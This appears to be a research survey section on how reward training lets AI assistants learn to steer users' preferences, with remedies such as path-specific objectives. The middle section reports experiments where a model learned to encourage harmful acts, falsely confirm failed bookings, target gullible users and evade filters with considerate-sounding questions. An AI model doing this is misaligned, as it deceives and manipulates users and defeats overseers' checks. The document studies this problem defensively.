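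### A path from the question to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to spot this problem before training starts. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. Each point in the diagram is a decision, a reward or a fact about the world.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact X if it can change its reward by changing X. More exactly, let U be the total reward and d a decision the agent could have made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

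E[U if X were as d would make it] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent knows when it decides. Everything except X stays as the agent's actual decision leaves it. In the eulogy example, the best policy asks the leading question and scores 0.75. If users' wishes were instead as the neutral question would leave them, it would score 0.60. The numbers differ, so the assistant has a control incentive on what users want.

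Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. Here the chain is

question → what the user wants at the end → reward.

One example is a system that picks posts for a social media feed and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which in turn influence what they click. More emotional users may click more predictably, so the system can earn more reward by making users more emotional.

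Their remedy is to stop rewarding the system for changing users' opinions, although its posts may still change them. Instead of counting real clicks, the developers train a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on before the posts changed their opinions, and reward the system for those predicted clicks. The predictions mustn't include the effects of earlier posts, so the developers could train the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen it alone.

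A diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. It can also miss other routes to the same incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) warns that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can replace it. For example, a developer might stop counting satisfied users and count requests for revisions instead. People who have settled for a short eulogy will probably request fewer revisions, so training would again reward steering users towards one.

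### Whose wishes should count?

If the wish at the end is a bad standard, the obvious alternative is the wish at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this has problems too. They extend the usual model of step-by-step decisions by letting the person change. At each step the world is in a state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action a can affect both:

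P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

The reward for a step, R_θ(s, a, next s), depends on which version of the person, θ, evaluates it. Two versions can disagree about whether the same action is good, so someone has to decide which version's evaluation to use.

In one of their examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he will become a believer and want more. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, showing him the theories scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him, and once converted, Bob would agree with it.

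Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each.

| What counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | Rewards influence that makes later moments easier to please |
| Their wishes at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the influence |
| Their wishes at the start | Can lock them into wishes they would have outgrown |
| The wishes they would have had without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping them reach better ones |
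| Their wishes at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave almost nothing the assistant can do |
| Only the immediate step | Makes the assistant less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person must be at least as well off as if the assistant did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Preference training on finished replies comes closest to using the wishes users have at the end, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Most clarification research trains with a fixed hidden intent, which comes closest to using the wishes users have at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if the user would soon have questioned them.

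Judging an assistant by the wishes a user starts with doesn't even stop it from influencing the user. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that counts only his present ambition would talk him into becoming one, and would count that as a success even though he would be miserable.

The length of training conversations also matters. An assistant can't learn a three-turn trick if training counts rewards only one turn ahead. Influence can also lower reward at first, and a short conversation ends before later gains make up the loss. Suppose that winning a user over annoys them enough to take off 1.2, but each later task then scores 0.9 instead of 0.4. Two later tasks gain back only 1.0, so steering lowers the total reward, but three gain back 1.5, so it raises the total. Carroll and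 colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the person can change only once and permanently. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the person earns more total reward once the horizon is long enough.

Clarification training rewards an assistant for how the conversation goes after its reply, so that it can learn to ask useful questions. This can also reward leading questions that steer users towards wishes that are easier to meet. Scoring each reply on its own wouldn't solve the problem, because some influence works immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks but erodes readers' trust, and a system trained on longer-term results can learn to avoid it.

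*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that an assistant's goal is incomplete until someone says which of a person's changing preferences count. It argues that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it rather than aim for neutrality. That seems right, but the paper leaves the hard part, telling good influence from bad, to whoever writes the reward.

### Models that learned to win approval

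Experiments have shown models learning to manipulate simulated users for a reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small open model Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and training made the replies they liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests. Within a few rounds it had learned to do harm in all four kinds of conversation:

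- When users of a therapy chatbot described a temptation such as drugs or theft, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

The unsure users most resemble the undecided users in clarification research. They had no strong wish at the start, and the model learned to push them towards the choice that led to better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because the simulated users always had a good experience after the harmful choice.

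They then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only some would approve of harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

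Average scores would hardly show this. Suppose only 2% of the people who want a eulogy can be steered, all of them arrive with the hard wish, and the assistant can recognise them. Steering raises its chance of success with each of them from 40% to 90%, but a developer would see the overall score rise only from 0.60 to 0.61. In the 2024 experiments, the trained models often scored no differently from the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference at all.

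One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model scored better on publicly available safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful practice conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

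This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the eulogy example. The assistant can't deliver what the user wants, so it asks a question that makes them want it less. The question sounds considerate, which is probably why the filter didn't remove it. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

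The experiments are limited because they used only simulated users, conversations of one or two turns, and models that are now old. Larger models of that time, up to Gemma 2 27B, learned similar behaviour. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse, although better training methods might be more stable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026) offers a more recent remedy, which updates the rules during training. A language model regularly reads practice conversations and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and a judge model applies those penalties to every conversation. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone kept raising the reward but eventually lowered scores on outside tests. With the penalties, training could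 run longer and gave better results, including in multi-turn conversations. But a language model still has to notice the bad habits, and the 2024 filters failed on exactly those that looked like ordinary concern.

Some developers train models on users' behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learns to predict feedback signals from real users and rewards a model for earning them, alongside other goals such as safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports 15 rounds of improving a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. These papers show that this risky kind of reward is in commercial use, though neither shows that a model steered users.

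### Does a fixed intent solve the problem?

Most clarification training rewards matching the intent recorded in advance, not winning the user's approval. If the simulated user's instructions call for a eulogy full of stories, a short one fails, however pleased the simulated user seems. Under this kind of reward, the leading question in the eulogy example would score 0.48 at best. If the simulated user doesn't change its mind, the question wastes a turn. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the leading question in either case.

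Scoring against a recorded intent makes steering much less likely to arise from methods like STaR-GATE than from training on approval, but this protects only the part of the reward that depends on that intent. CollabLLM also rewards the assistant for how engaging a judge finds it. Even with a fixed goal, an assistant can exploit its simulator in other ways, such as asking vague questions that make the simulated user reveal more. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that with a very predictable simulated user, an agent's training reward kept rising while its real competence fell. Making the simulator's replies more varied helped.

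The fixed intent also hides the effects of steering. Berant and colleagues give the simulated user one meaning of each question before the conversation starts. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 plays people with hidden preferences that stay the same throughout conversations of up to eight rounds. An assistant could ask such users any number of leading questions without changing what they want. If it picked up the habit for some other reason, such as imitating salespeople in its training data, these tests wouldn't show its effect on people.

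Real users do change their minds. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who, while setting up a voice assistant, asked for a female voice and accepted a Colombian one. After some problems with it, the user asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated version of this user asked for the later choice as soon as the subject came up, without the experience that had led the real user to want it.

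The instructions for the simulated user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) let it "realize a different need", but describe this as rare. Occasional changes of mind make the simulated user more realistic, but they would reveal steering only if they depended on what the assistant said, roughly as real people's do.

Searches of recent research papers found no direct test of whether models trained to ask clarifying questions steer users' preferences. The GATE study offers related evidence. GPT-4's questions left average judgments unchanged, but GPT-4 had not been trained to score well on the answers.

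Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly assigning people to an assistant from before or after clarification training and comparing what they want at the end. In the eulogy example, 40% would want the short version after neutral questions and 70% after leading ones. With about 40 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting a shift from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 in each group, and detecting one confined to 2% of users would take far more. The researchers would also have to know which wishes are easy for the assistant to meet, because only a shift towards those would suggest steering.

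### Scoring against what people wanted beforehand

Developers who train on real conversations could copy the simulated set-up by asking users what they want before the assistant says anything, then scoring the result against their answers. This removes the reward for steering, but it also penalises the assistant when users change their minds in ways they would welcome.

Suppose the assistant mentions, without steering users, that the chapel allows each speaker five minutes, and half of those who wanted a eulogy full of stories sensibly decide on a short one. The assistant scores 0.75 if judged by the wishes users end up with, which is now a fair score. It scores 0.48 if judged by the wishes they recorded, the same as when it steered them, so training on that score would teach it not to mention the time limit.

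Recorded wishes also go out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on one snapshot of someone's moral preferences may fail to predict their later decisions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personal assistants that treat their current picture of a user as a fixed target.

Some wishes can't serve as a standard. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) deals with subjective qualities in recommendations and notes that there is no correct answer to check a clarification against. If someone asks for a "warm" eulogy but has only a vague idea of what that means, recording the word beforehand does little to establish what would satisfy them.

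### Penalising unnatural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for ordinary changes of mind. They first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then estimate how the same people's preferences would change under a recommender that shows items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender, and call these changes *natural preference shifts*.

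The reward for each chosen item is the sum of three values:

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes. One recommender in the table looked only at the next choice, while the other two used reinforcement learning over many choices.

| Total value of the chosen items | Next choice only | Many choices, no penalty | Many choices, with penalty |
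|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that looked further ahead drove users towards one set of tastes. It got the most engagement, with items that the same users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and greatly raised the other two values, which it was bound to do because training rewarded them directly. The ranking also held when the system learned from the predictive model rather than from the simulated users, although that model overestimated how well the unpenalised system did.

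No real people took part, and the researchers built an environment in which influencing users would increase the reward. They acknowledge that their method also penalises harmless shifts. The eulogy example shows how sensitive the result is to the weights. Suppose nobody would have changed their mind without the assistant, so that natural and initial wishes are the same. The neutral question then scores 3 × 0.60 = 1.80, and the leading question scores 0.75 + 0.48 + 0.48 = 1.71, so the penalty works. If the developer leaves out the value measured by natural wishes, the leading question wins by 1.23 to 1.20.

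The honest remark about the chapel also scores 1.71, because nobody would have thought of the time limit without help. Natural shifts protect only the changes that people would have made anyway, not those they make because they learned something from the assistant.

### Taking the profit out of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, neither reward nor penalise changes in what people want. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example. Their objective counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part:

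score of an action = reward if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent takes the long way, because its objective treats the person as still standing there whatever it does. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short way. (It doesn't help them out, since the reward never mentions that.)

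This objective wouldn't reward an assistant for persuading people to want a short eulogy. But if a cousin told them about the time limit and they changed their minds, the assistant would get full credit for writing the short version, whereas an assistant scored on recorded wishes would lose credit for it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But it didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence users is therefore enough only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that it is.

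The table compares the objectives on the eulogy example. It assumes that the leading question and the honest remark persuade the same people and are otherwise as informative as the neutral question.

| Objective | Neutral question | Leading question | Honest remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes at the end | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wishes recorded beforehand | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sum of current, initial and natural values | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
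| Path-specific | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

None of the objectives distinguishes the last two columns, because none depends on how people came to change their minds. The path-specific objective does the least damage, since it doesn't penalize the assistant for telling people something useful. But it doesn't reward this either, so even a small penalty for length would train the assistant to leave the remark out.

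The reward would have to judge the influence itself to separate the columns, for example by checking whether the assistant's claims were accurate and whether the user could see the alternatives. OpenAI's rules for its models are consistent with this, since they forbid the models to decide privately what someone really wants. A judge model could apply such standards, but it might miss subtle cases, as the filters did with the question about the weather in New York.

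*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) suggests a different target. It trains a coding assistant to write code that leaves the programmer able to solve more tasks, more quickly, rather than code that another model considers correct. A reward like this might discourage an assistant from narrowing someone's options, but it may be hard to apply to requests such as writing a eulogy, where it is unclear what the text should enable the mourner to do.

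For a settled need such as step-free access, scoring against a recorded intent seems good enough, because few guests would later be glad they had changed their minds about it. For wishes that a conversation might properly change, the path-specific objective looks better, but it is harder to apply because it requires estimating what the same person would have wanted if the assistant had asked something else. Experiments can't provide that estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers would need a simulated user whose wishes respond to questions as a real person's do.
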